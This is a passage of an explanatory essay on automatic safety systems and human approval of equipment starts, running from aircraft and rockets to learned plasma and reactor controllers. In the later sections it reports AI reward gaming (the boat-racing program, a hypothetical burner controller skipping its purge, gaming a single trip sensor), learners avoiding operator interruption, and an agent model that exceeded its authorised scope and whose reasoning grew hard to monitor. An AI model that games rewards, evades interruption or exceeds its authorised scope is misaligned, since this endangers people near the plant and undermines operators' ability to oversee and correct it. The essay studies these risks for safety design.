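A design that prevented operators from stopping the emergency pumps would have saved the core that day. But the pumps can also start when nothing is wrong, and someone then has to be able to stop them. After the accident, the NRC let operators keep the stop command but required them to keep the water flowing until instruments showed that the reactor's coolant was well below its boiling point. This condition is a permissive on stopping, like the permissives that other plants place on starting.

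### Two automatic systems that take over an aircraft

A fighter pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness because blood drains from the brain, and a working aircraft may then fly into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died this way in the last two months of 2014, as the US Air Force was beginning to install a system to prevent these crashes.

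The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. A pilot can override it. The delay helps prevent unnecessary activations, much as voting among sensors does in a reactor, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. If nobody has pulled up by then, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else, so requiring the pilot's approval would defeat the system's purpose.

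The best current count is from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The head of its Israeli subsidiary, Tal Galor, said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system and have an interest in a high number, but the individual cases are fairly convincing. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who passed out in flight and later met the engineers who had tested the system.

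The flight tests support the same conclusion. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests resembled real emergencies, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%. They are weaker evidence of how often the system would pull up for no reason on an ordinary flight, which is presumably what many pilots feared. Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F 16 Pilot* reports that the fighter community was among the system's early opponents. The US Navy is now preparing to install it on two of its aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

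The strongest case against automatic protection is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave it a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The aircraft had two sensors for that angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any one flight. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, the sensor in use gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

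In the table's terms, MCAS was one channel alone. In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on the pilots to make up for this, and assumed that they would recognise the fault and counter it within a few seconds. Reactor analysts would not have made that assumption. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely, but they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and an airline cannot count on having one there.

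Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the two sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a set amount. This "both" arrangement, which usually suits starts, makes sense here. Pilots can fly a 737 MAX without MCAS, so a missed action is a fairly small problem, but a wrong one can destroy the aircraft. Whether an action is called protective is therefore a poor guide to how many channels should have to agree. The designer has to compare the harm a missed action would do on the particular machine with the harm a wrong one would do.

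### Escaping from a rocket

NASA made the same comparison for two of its crewed rockets and reached different conclusions. On the Saturn V Moon rocket, an automatic system could fire the escape rocket above the crew's capsule during about the first two minutes of flight. It was set to act if two engines failed, if the vehicle rotated too fast, or if at least two of the three wires between the spacecraft and the rocket broke. Engineers reserved automatic aborts for failures that might leave the crew no time to react. For slower failures, the commander decided whether to abort and turned a handle to do it.

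The automatic system never had to save an Apollo crew, but it worked in a real emergency during a test flight in May 1965. A small booster carrying an unoccupied capsule spun out of control and broke up soon after launch. The breakup cut the wires, which triggered the escape rocket, and the capsule came down safely.

The earlier Gemini spacecraft had ejection seats, and only the astronauts could fire them. Engineers expected Gemini's Titan II rocket to give more warning, because its propellants ignite on contact, so they were less likely to mix in quantity and explode. On 12 December 1965, the engines of Gemini 6 lit and then shut down after little more than a second. An electrical plug had dropped out of the rocket's base too early, which started the clock in the cabin as if the rocket had lifted off. If the rocket had left the pad, it would have fallen back and exploded, so the mission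 rules called for the crew to eject.

Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford stayed in their seats. Schirra had felt no movement and correctly judged that the rocket was still on the pad. Ejecting could have injured or killed them, and would have wrecked the cabin. They flew three days later. Schirra based his judgement on whether he could feel acceleration, which the clock did not measure. An automatic system could have used an accelerometer to get the same information, but Gemini had no such system, and one that relied on the plug alone would have ejected them.

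An automatic escape system can also act wrongly on the ground. In December 1966 a Soviet launch team called off the flight of an uncrewed Soyuz, and workers returned to the pad. About half an hour later the escape rocket fired because gyroscopes left running had registered the Earth's rotation as a dangerous tilt. This started a fire that destroyed the vehicle and killed at least one person. The designers had evidently not planned for a launch vehicle that stayed on the pad with its escape system still armed.

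### Destroying a rocket

A rocket that strays towards a town threatens people who never agreed to the risk, so launch sites need a way to destroy it. For decades, a safety officer on the ground watched the rocket's track and sent a radio command to destroy it if it crossed a line. After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, its two boosters kept flying until an officer destroyed them.

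Launch operators have since moved much of this decision on board. An autonomous flight safety system calculates the rocket's position from satellite navigation and inertial sensors and checks it against rules that safety staff wrote before the launch. In February 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from Florida with such a system as its primary means of termination. The onboard computer reacts faster than an officer and does not need a radio link. It also saves money on tracking stations and staff, which matters to a company that launches every few days.

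The old arrangement could also lead to wrong decisions. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron about four minutes after lift-off because they had lost its tracking data. The rocket was flying correctly, but a contractor had set up the ground equipment wrongly. Given what they knew, the officials were right to end the flight, since they could no longer tell where the rocket was going. An onboard system would not have needed the link that failed, and Rocket Lab adopted one in 2019.

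People still decide where the lines go, but they do it days or months before launch, when they have time to check one another's work. Automation also cannot make up for weaknesses in the equipment it triggers. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the onboard system fired the explosives after the vehicle lost control, but the rocket tumbled for about another 40 seconds before it broke up. SpaceX strengthened the explosives before the next flight.

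## What changes when a learned controller runs the process

The burner control, the reactor trip and the rocket's onboard destruct system follow rules that people wrote and other people checked. A learned controller also follows a rule, called its policy, but a training program arrived at that rule by trial and error. Engineers decide what the controller can sense, what it can adjust and how to score the results, but not what it will do in each situation. Afterwards, they often can't explain why it acted as it did.

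### How engineers train one

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, including one tested at DIII-D, a fusion research machine in San Diego. The machine is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for nuclear fusion. The plasma has to keep its shape and stay off the walls, and instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Normally, one program works out the plasma's outline from magnetic sensors, and another compares it with the target and adjusts the magnetic coils. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing both programs with one neural network that turns sensor readings directly into commands for 18 coils, 4,000 times a second.

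The team trained the network in a simulator because a controller that learns by trial and error makes many mistakes while training. The simulator models both the plasma and the power supplies, so the network had to learn within the limits of the real hardware. Aleksei Zolotarev, whose company Next Step Fusion built the controller, told NS Energy that they "just drop the agent into the environment" and let it explore while another part of the system scores the results.

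At DIII-D, the reward was a score of 1 when the plasma matched its target exactly, about 0.37 when the outline was 4 cm off on average, and 0.1 at 8 cm. The team scored the outline, the plasma's centre and the X-point, where the magnetic field crosses itself. They gave most weight to whichever was worst, so that the network could not make up for a large error in one with precision in the others. If the plasma strayed more than 16 cm, the simulated run ended.

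Training adjusts the network to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. At DIII-D, γ was 0.9 and each step lasted a millisecond. A reward ten milliseconds away counted about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward fifty milliseconds away about half a percent. This discounting suits a plasma that can escape in milliseconds, but it means training barely rewards the network for preparing for anything a second ahead.

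During training, a second network estimated this sum from the simulator's exact data and guided the first. The controller needed about 500,000 interactions on average, which took less than a day on a computing cluster. The team varied the starting temperatures and added noise to the sensor readings, hoping that the real machine would behave like another of these variations. They then installed the trained network at DIII-D without further tuning.

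### Why nobody can read the result

Going by its published dimensions, the DIII-D network has about 38,400 weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals on their way from 132 inputs to 18 outputs. Anyone with the file could print the weights and calculate exactly what the network would command for any set of readings. But no line of the printout would correspond to an instruction such as "if the plasma drifts outwards, strengthen the outer coils", because any such strategy would be spread across thousands of weights.

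A written start sequence differs from a learned controller, and one project used both. In *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, Lee and Kim took a simulated reactor from zero to full power in seven hours and 43 minutes. They wrote if-then rules for the steps with clear triggers, such as withdrawing the control rods to step 49, or pressing the turbine's run-up button when the synchronisation light is on. An inspector can read these rules, ask why the number is 49, and test what happens if the light fails.

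Lee and Kim used a learned network for a step that written procedures describe poorly. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons, and operators gradually dilute it to raise the power. Lee and Kim also tried a simple written rule for this step. The rule reached the intermediate target of 8% power in 9,809 seconds but kept overshooting. The network took 12,837 seconds and then held the power within 1% of the target. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the network, because the rule was a single line that the researchers did not refine. Still, it suggests why engineers might accept a controller they cannot read.

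Engineers can learn a lot about such a controller by measuring what it does. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026) describes newer work at DIII-D in which the network has an extra output that estimates how far the plasma is from its target shape. The researchers used this output to find which sensors mattered most, and these were mostly near the points that define the shape, as a physicist would expect. This is a useful check on what information the network uses, but it doesn't show how the network will act on it.

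A learned controller's performance can be measured even when its commands are hard to explain. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, December 2025) describes a small language model trained to write control-rod commands for a simulated reactor. The model learned from examples of commands and the power changes they produced, without reinforcement learning. The researchers tested each version in 2,000 simulated runs. When they increased the training examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the share of runs that ended within 1% of the target power rose from 6% to 92%.

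The model also moved only the second of two banks of rods in 76% of its commands, although only 30% of its training examples did so. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards the most reliable method, but they acknowledge that every simulated run began with the two banks in the same positions, which may have favoured the second bank. The cause of the model's preference is much less certain than the preference itself. Moving only the second bank might still work from other starting positions if reliability explains the preference, but it might not if the starting positions do.

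### Tests on real equipment

Learned controllers now commonly succeed in simulation. In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, they followed a small reactor's power target more closely than a standard feedback controller did when the power readings were noisy, but they had not yet been tested on hardware. Tests on real equipment are rarer, and in most of them the learned controller has taken over a process that was already running.

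*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller to command all the magnetic coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The work made deep reinforcement learning well known in fusion. In a follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), the machine's standard procedure created the plasma. At 0.45 seconds into the discharge, the learned controller took over and was meant to hold the plasma's shape for one second. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a controller at DIII-D had the more protective task of steering the plasma away from a disturbance that can end a discharge.

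Subbotin and colleagues also let the standard controls start the plasma at DIII-D. Their network took over partway through a discharge, often near the end, so that a failure would not spoil other scientists' experiments. In one test they let it run for three seconds, although its training runs had lasted at most one second. It kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Later versions, trained with an improved treatment of plasma pressure, did better. Over 11 discharges, the plasma's outline was mostly within about 1.2 cm of the target on average, although the X-point was typically about 4 cm too high or too low.

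The 2026 tests were more ambitious, because the target shape changed during the discharge and 33 of the 114 magnetic sensors were out of service. The learned controller coped with the missing sensors. But when Sorokin and colleagues compared it with DIII-D's conventional controller in a simulator, it was less accurate, with an average shape error of 4.5 cm against 1.9 cm on one task. On the real machine, the X-point was 6.9 cm off in that task, compared with 2.8 cm in one simulator and 1.0 cm in another. The researchers suspect that a constant error in the raw sensor readings, which the conventional system's calibration corrects, took their network outside the range of its training. The plasma stayed safely in its intended configuration throughout.

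Google's data centres went from human approval to direct software control in about two years. In 2016, DeepMind's software recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators carried them out. The operators found this laborious, so in 2018 Google let the software apply the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software picks the best combination that meets the safety limits. This method of prediction followed by search is closely related to the one used at DIII-D. A local control system checks each instruction before acting on it, and operators can return to conventional control at any time. Google reported saving about 30% of cooling energy on average. In later trials at two commercial sites, DeepMind and Google reported savings of about 9% and 13%.

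In early 2022 the Japanese company Yokogawa let a learned controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The controller adjusted the valves of a distillation column that used waste heat. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because conventional automation could not handle the changing conditions. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and Yokogawa reported that it used about 40% less steam than manual control. The figures come from the companies that built and bought the system, but the owner presumably found the controller useful, since it kept it for normal production.

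The first reactor in this group is PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. According to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026), its output would power about ten microwave ovens. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that researchers had adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho, first with an ordinary automatic control loop and then with a reinforcement-learning model. The instructions went through a cloud service in Virginia to an auxiliary control rod, and nobody at the reactor moved a rod by hand.

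The PUR-1 controller smoothed small fluctuations in a reactor that was already operating. The announcement gives no performance figures and does not mention who started the reactor. Students who visit PUR-1 practise its start-up procedure, and its operators need a federal licence, so a licensed person probably started it in the usual way. Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, lists three licensed operators, including himself, on the team for a related project on "semi-autonomous control". Idaho National Laboratory is clearer about stopping, and says the reactor's own safety systems stayed in full control throughout and could overrule the controller.

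### Approving a policy

When an operator presses start on the gas burner, she authorises a fixed sequence that she can look up. If a learned controller runs the burner, she authorises a policy, which specifies an action for every possible set of readings, and the sequence will depend on readings that haven't been taken when she presses start.

This is also true of ordinary feedback control to some extent. The burner's motorised valve responds to unpredicted changes in steam pressure, and few operators could write down the equation that governs it. But an engineer can, and can often calculate in advance how the valve will respond to a sudden change in demand. The operator relies on that analysis without repeating it, whereas with a learned controller she relies mostly on a record of tests.

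Her approval is therefore only as reliable as that record, and it applies only to the particular network that engineers tested. Retraining can change a controller's behaviour without changing the button or the display. At DIII-D, for instance, the earlier controllers' errors grew as the plasma pressure rose, but those of later controllers trained on the same task did not. Approval of one generation would have given an operator little reason to approve the other.

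Some conditions for handing over to a learned controller are easy to check even if its policy is unreadable. Each of the 2025 controllers worked with only one arrangement of the panel that connects DIII-D's coils to their power supplies. Before the 2026 tests, staff inspected the sensors and recorded which were out of service. Conditions like these could serve as permissives, so that the controller cannot take over unless the wiring and sensors match what engineers tested. This would prevent some foreseeable mistakes.

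### When running the process includes starting things

A person can keep the start command and still lose control over when equipment starts. Suppose a plant has an automatic recycling boiler, which relights whenever the steam pressure drops below a set level. The owner installs a learned controller that cannot issue the start command and may only change that level. The controller can still light the burner by raising the level above the current pressure.

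A learned controller is likely to start equipment often, since much of the saving it brings comes from deciding what should run. In a large cooling plant, efficiency depends on how many chillers and pumps are working at once, and each extra one has to be started. Requiring a person to approve every start would lose part of the saving. Most of these starts don't need approval anyway, because a cooling pump that starts at the wrong moment mainly wastes electricity.

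Starting and running a reactor can involve the same physical action. Operators withdraw control rods to start the chain reaction and move them again to adjust the power. The difference is how far the rods move and what state the reactor is in. At PUR-1, the learned model moved only an auxiliary rod, which presumably could change the power only slightly. If so, the choice of rod did more to keep startup under human control than any rule about who presses a button.

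Defining a start by its effect on the hazard is therefore safer than defining it by the name of the command. Engineers would have to identify which equipment responds to each setting the controller can change. The Coast Guard's boiler rule happens to help because it lets a boiler's designers leave the operator in charge of changing the main set-points.

### Start-ups are rare in the data

A plant that goes through one eight-hour startup a year spends about 0.1% of the year starting. A controller that learned from that plant's records would have learned almost entirely from steady operation. The few hours of startup would include some of the plant's most dangerous conditions, such as a cold furnace or a reactor whose power is still rising.

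Simulators can correct this imbalance because engineers choose where each run begins. Lee and Kim trained their network on the boron dilution for about 1,400 simulated attempts, far more than any operator will perform. Sorokin and colleagues picked 120 varied plasma shapes from over 329,000 records, because random choices would almost never have included the extremes. For their 2025 tests, by contrast, Subbotin and colleagues assumed that the controller would take over during the steady phase of a discharge, with the plasma already close to its target shape, so the training did not prepare the network to create a plasma.

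A harder problem is establishing that the simulator models start-ups accurately. Engineers check simulators against measurements, but they have fewer measurements of start-ups than of normal running, and fewer still of start-ups in which something failed. Neither simulator predicted the 6.9 cm error at DIII-D, even though it occurred at an operating point that staff knew well enough to have tuned the conventional controller for it. Errors could easily be larger in less familiar conditions.

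Unfortunately, learned control looks most attractive in these same conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor* explores it for a ship's reactor that has to rely on the natural circulation of its cooling water, because conventional control methods work poorly in that state. A learned controller doesn't need explicit equations, but it must learn from a simulator or a plant, and the simulator has to be accurate about conditions that engineers find hard to model.

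Subbotin and colleagues suggest confining a fusion power plant's learned controller to the range of states it was trained on, and treating any state outside that range as a failure that triggers the machine's protection. This is close to what engineers call runtime assurance. Under that policy, a controller trained as theirs was at DIII-D would have no role in starting the plant.

### Meeting the reward without meeting its purpose

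In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The training had worked correctly, but the designers wanted the boat to finish the race and the reward didn't include that.

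A similar mistake with a burner could be lethal. Suppose engineers reward a controller for producing steam quickly and penalise it for wasting heat. The purge before ignition delays the steam and blows warm air up the chimney. Most starts have no leftover gas in the furnace, so a shorter purge improves the score and does no harm. Unless the simulator includes leaking gas valves and explosions often enough, training will push the controller towards skipping the purge. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the purge to a written interlock that the controller cannot change.

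Some unplanned strategies are good. In winter, Google's cooling software used the cold weather to produce colder water than usual, which saved energy, and an operator praised it. Before anyone had examined it, though, this strategy would have looked much like a harmful one, because in both cases the engineers would see an unfamiliar pattern of commands and a good score.

The average score can also fail to show that a controller has become less dependable. Sorokin and colleagues tested a version of their controller trained without the extra output for the plasma's shape. The two versions' average rewards were almost identical, at 0.415 compared with 0.414, but the lengths of the simulated runs varied far more without the extra output. The researchers took this as a sign that many runs had ended early because the plasma strayed too far.

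### What a controller learns from being stopped

If a controller keeps learning while people supervise it, it also learns from their interventions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, gives the example of a robot that earns reward by sorting boxes in a warehouse and a larger reward by carrying in boxes from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person switches it off and brings it indoors. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even when the weather is fine.

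Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it ends up with the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Whether this happens depends on how the learning algorithm updates its estimates of reward. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, they update the estimate with the reward just received plus a value for what comes next. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action available, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action that actually occurred, even if a person forced it.

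How operator interruptions affect what a controller learns depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose running a second pump earns 10 units of reward if nobody interferes and nothing if an operator stops it, and the operator stops it half the time. Running only one pump earns 7. Sarsa estimates the second pump's value at 5, the average of 10 and 0, and learns to leave it off. Q-learning estimates its value at 10 and keeps starting it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not, although a small change to Sarsa fixes this. One condition is that the learner keeps exploring, so the operator cannot stop it every time during training.

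The result doesn't guarantee obedience. A safely interruptible learner has no incentive to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't treat them as corrections either. If the operator stops the second pump because it is dangerous, the Q-learning controller will keep trying to start it, and someone will have to stop it each time. To prevent this, engineers would have to correct the reward or block the action.

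The problem hardly arises for a controller that learns only in a simulator and then stops learning. The DIII-D networks did not adapt to anything the operators did during a discharge. But the problem could return if engineers retrain a controller on plant records, because those records will include every time an operator stepped in. The controller might learn to avoid the situations in which operators interrupt, which may not be the dangerous ones.

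Simulated trips can have a similar effect, which designers often want. When the plasma strayed more than 16 cm in the 2025 training, the run ended and the network lost all later reward, so training favored staying well inside that limit. This incentive is harmless if the trip depends on the true state of the process, as it did in the simulator. But if the trip depends on a single sensor, the controller can get the same reward by keeping that sensor's reading low, whatever is happening elsewhere.

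### Agents with wider powers

Companies now also use large language models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating software and writing their own programs. In September 2026, the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that people had authorised. OpenAI has also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

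Little of this applies to the controllers at DIII-D or PUR-1. The DIII-D network can produce only 18 numbers between −10 and +10, which set the power supplies for the coils. It can command the wrong voltage, but it can't find a password or send a message to another computer. Even the language model that Lee and colleagues trained for reactor control wrote only six numbers, which the researchers passed to a simulator.

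The evidence matters more if a company gives a general-purpose agent access to a plant's control software, perhaps to plan maintenance or schedule production. An agent that can edit settings and run programs may have several ways to start a machine, including some that nobody thought of when they took the start button off its screen. Broad access to a plant's network therefore weakens the kind of protection that the Goldsboro switch gave. Even an agent that intends no harm could start a machine by continuing a task when it should have asked first.

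Such agents often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, so an operator could read the plan for a start much as she reads a written sequence. This makes them easier to supervise than a control network only if the written reasoning matches what they go on to do, and OpenAI's report is a reason not to rely on that.

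## What a person's approval before a start can catch

An operator can refuse an AI system's request to start a process even if she can't interpret the controller's neural network or rely on an agent's written reasoning. The protection this gives depends on how often she recognises an unsafe request. The rate of unsafe starts equals the rate of unsafe requests multiplied by the chance that she approves an unsafe request.

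Suppose a controller makes 1,000 start requests, of which 10 are unsafe. A reviewer who stops 70% of the unsafe ones and refuses 5% of the safe ones cuts unsafe starts from 10 to 3. She also refuses about 50 safe starts, so roughly seven in eight of her refusals are mistakes, which noticeably delay people waiting for steam. If approving becomes a habit and she stops only 20% of the unsafe requests, 8 unsafe starts go ahead, all logged as approved by a person.

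### Skill, reluctance and cost

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a paper on analysts who work with AI advice, uses signal detection theory to separate two reasons for missing an error. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a bad case from a good one. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before acting on a doubt.

A reviewer's detection rate can fall from 70% to 20% without any loss of sensitivity. In the standard version of the theory, this happens if she becomes so reluctant to refuse that she turns down only about one safe request in 800, instead of one in 20. Her colleagues may think she has improved, because she makes far fewer needless refusals. Training her to recognise faults would do little, because she already recognises them, and what needs to change is how much of a burden refusing is on her.

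Whether approval is worth having at all depends on what the errors cost. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test for choosing between a person and automation to detect failures. It takes the chances of misses and false alarms for each, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and how likely a failure is in the first place. Applied to a start, the same reasoning says that approval pays when

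p × d × H > (1 − p) × f × D + R

Here p is the share of requests that are unsafe, d is the share of unsafe requests that the reviewer stops, and f is the share of safe requests that she refuses. H is the harm from an unsafe start, D is the cost of a needless refusal, and R is the cost of one review.

With the numbers above, and ignoring the reviewer's time, requiring approval is worthwhile if an unsafe start does more than about seven times the harm of a needless refusal. If only one request in 10,000 is unsafe, the ratio has to exceed about 700. A furnace explosion easily exceeds that ratio, since a needless refusal loses perhaps an hour of steam, but a cooling pump starting at the wrong moment doesn't do enough harm to reach it.

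The test also lets us compare the person with an automatic check. Suppose the check stops half of the unsafe requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the safe ones. The person is the better choice if an unsafe start does more than about 20 times the harm of a refusal. A plant can also use both and let either refuse. If their errors are independent, which is a big assumption, this leaves 1.5 unsafe starts in 1,000 requests.

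### What reviewers caught in experiments

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested human approval by asking 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an AI agent that worked with email, documents and purchases. Half of the requests were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent has built a file from raw invoice rows and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name look fine, and a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the file to earlier steps.

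Each volunteer used one of four screens. The last two columns of the table apply the measured rates to 1,000 requests of which 10 are unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision | Unsafe actions per 1,000 requests | Needless refusals per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 5.5 | 83 |
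| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s | 4.3 | 99 |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 3.3 | 124 |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s | 2.4 | 140 |

Reviewers with a bare prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. More information cut that share substantially but also led reviewers to refuse more safe requests. Going from the barest screen to the fullest prevents about three more unsafe actions per 1,000 requests and causes about 58 more needless refusals. This is worthwhile if an unsafe action does more than about 19 times the harm of a needless refusal. The evidence for the last step, from the log to the linked screen, is much weaker. After adjustment, the linked screen did about 8 percentage points better, but the 95% interval ran from 20 points better to 4 points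 worse. The volunteers were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

People who approve every action do not do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved those 40% of the time. They did distinguish between them, as 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals probably reflect taste, since a person may be happy to have the extra phone call. It is harder to explain why 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

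Professionals miss errors too. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

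Those physicians might have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that isolates the effect of the machine's advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. So wrong suggestions made experts miss things they could normally see. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias.

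How much people miss also depends on the kind of error. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. An unsafe request in a plant with good interlocks will usually resemble the second kind, because the interlocks have already blocked requests with plainly wrong readings. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, although it was worth only 75 pence and went only to the top tenth of participants.

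Trained operators may do better than this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

But there is a stronger reason to think they would do worse, which is that people look less carefully for things they rarely find. Unsafe requests made up half of the total in Hossain's study, 39% in Yan's and 22% in Biro's, but in a well-run plant the share might be one in a thousand. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. After later experiments,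 the same group attributed this to a change in criterion, with sensitivity unchanged. Like the reluctant reviewer described earlier, the searchers had become less willing to report a tool but no worse at telling whether one was there.

### Therac-25: the key marked P

In the 1980s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable first had to move into position along with a filter. If the turntable was in the wrong place, the raw beam could hit the patient. AECL's earlier machines had separate hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died as a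 result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

When the software detected a minor problem, it paused the treatment and displayed "malfunction" with a number that the operator's manual did not explain. The operator could press P, for "proceed", to resume treatment without re-entering the settings. The machine allowed this up to five times. One therapist reported about 40 such malfunctions on some days, hardly any of which involved patient safety. AECL had also led operators to believe that an overdose was practically impossible.

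In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed a message that it had given no dose. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine stopped again with the same message. The operator kept pressing P until the key no longer restarted the treatment. AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in an ordinary treatment.

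In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the mistake and started the beam within a few seconds, but the software had already begun setting the magnets and missed the correction. The machine paused with the message "malfunction 54" and displayed a dose much lower than prescribed, so she pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get off the table when the second one hit him. He died five months later. The treatment room's camera was unplugged that day, and its intercom was broken.

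Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction with another patient, and the same message appeared. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She went straight in without pressing P, but the first pulse had already given him a fatal dose.

The operator was presumably just as sensitive and diligent on both days. With 40 harmless pauses a day, even a careful operator would learn to press P. On the first day, everything she knew about the dose came from the machine that had just given it, and the machine was wrong, but on the second she had a source of information that did not pass through the computer.

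An earlier change to the machine had weakened a check on the settings. AECL had originally planned for operators to set up the treatment in the room and then type the same values again at the console, so that the computer could compare the two. Operators complained that this was slow, so AECL let them copy each value by pressing return. This replaced a real comparison with repeated keystrokes, and it also made it possible to edit the settings faster than the software could process the changes.

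After the accidents, AECL added independent hardware to shut off the beam and stopped letting operators press P after a problem with the dose.

### Texas City: a start that people ran

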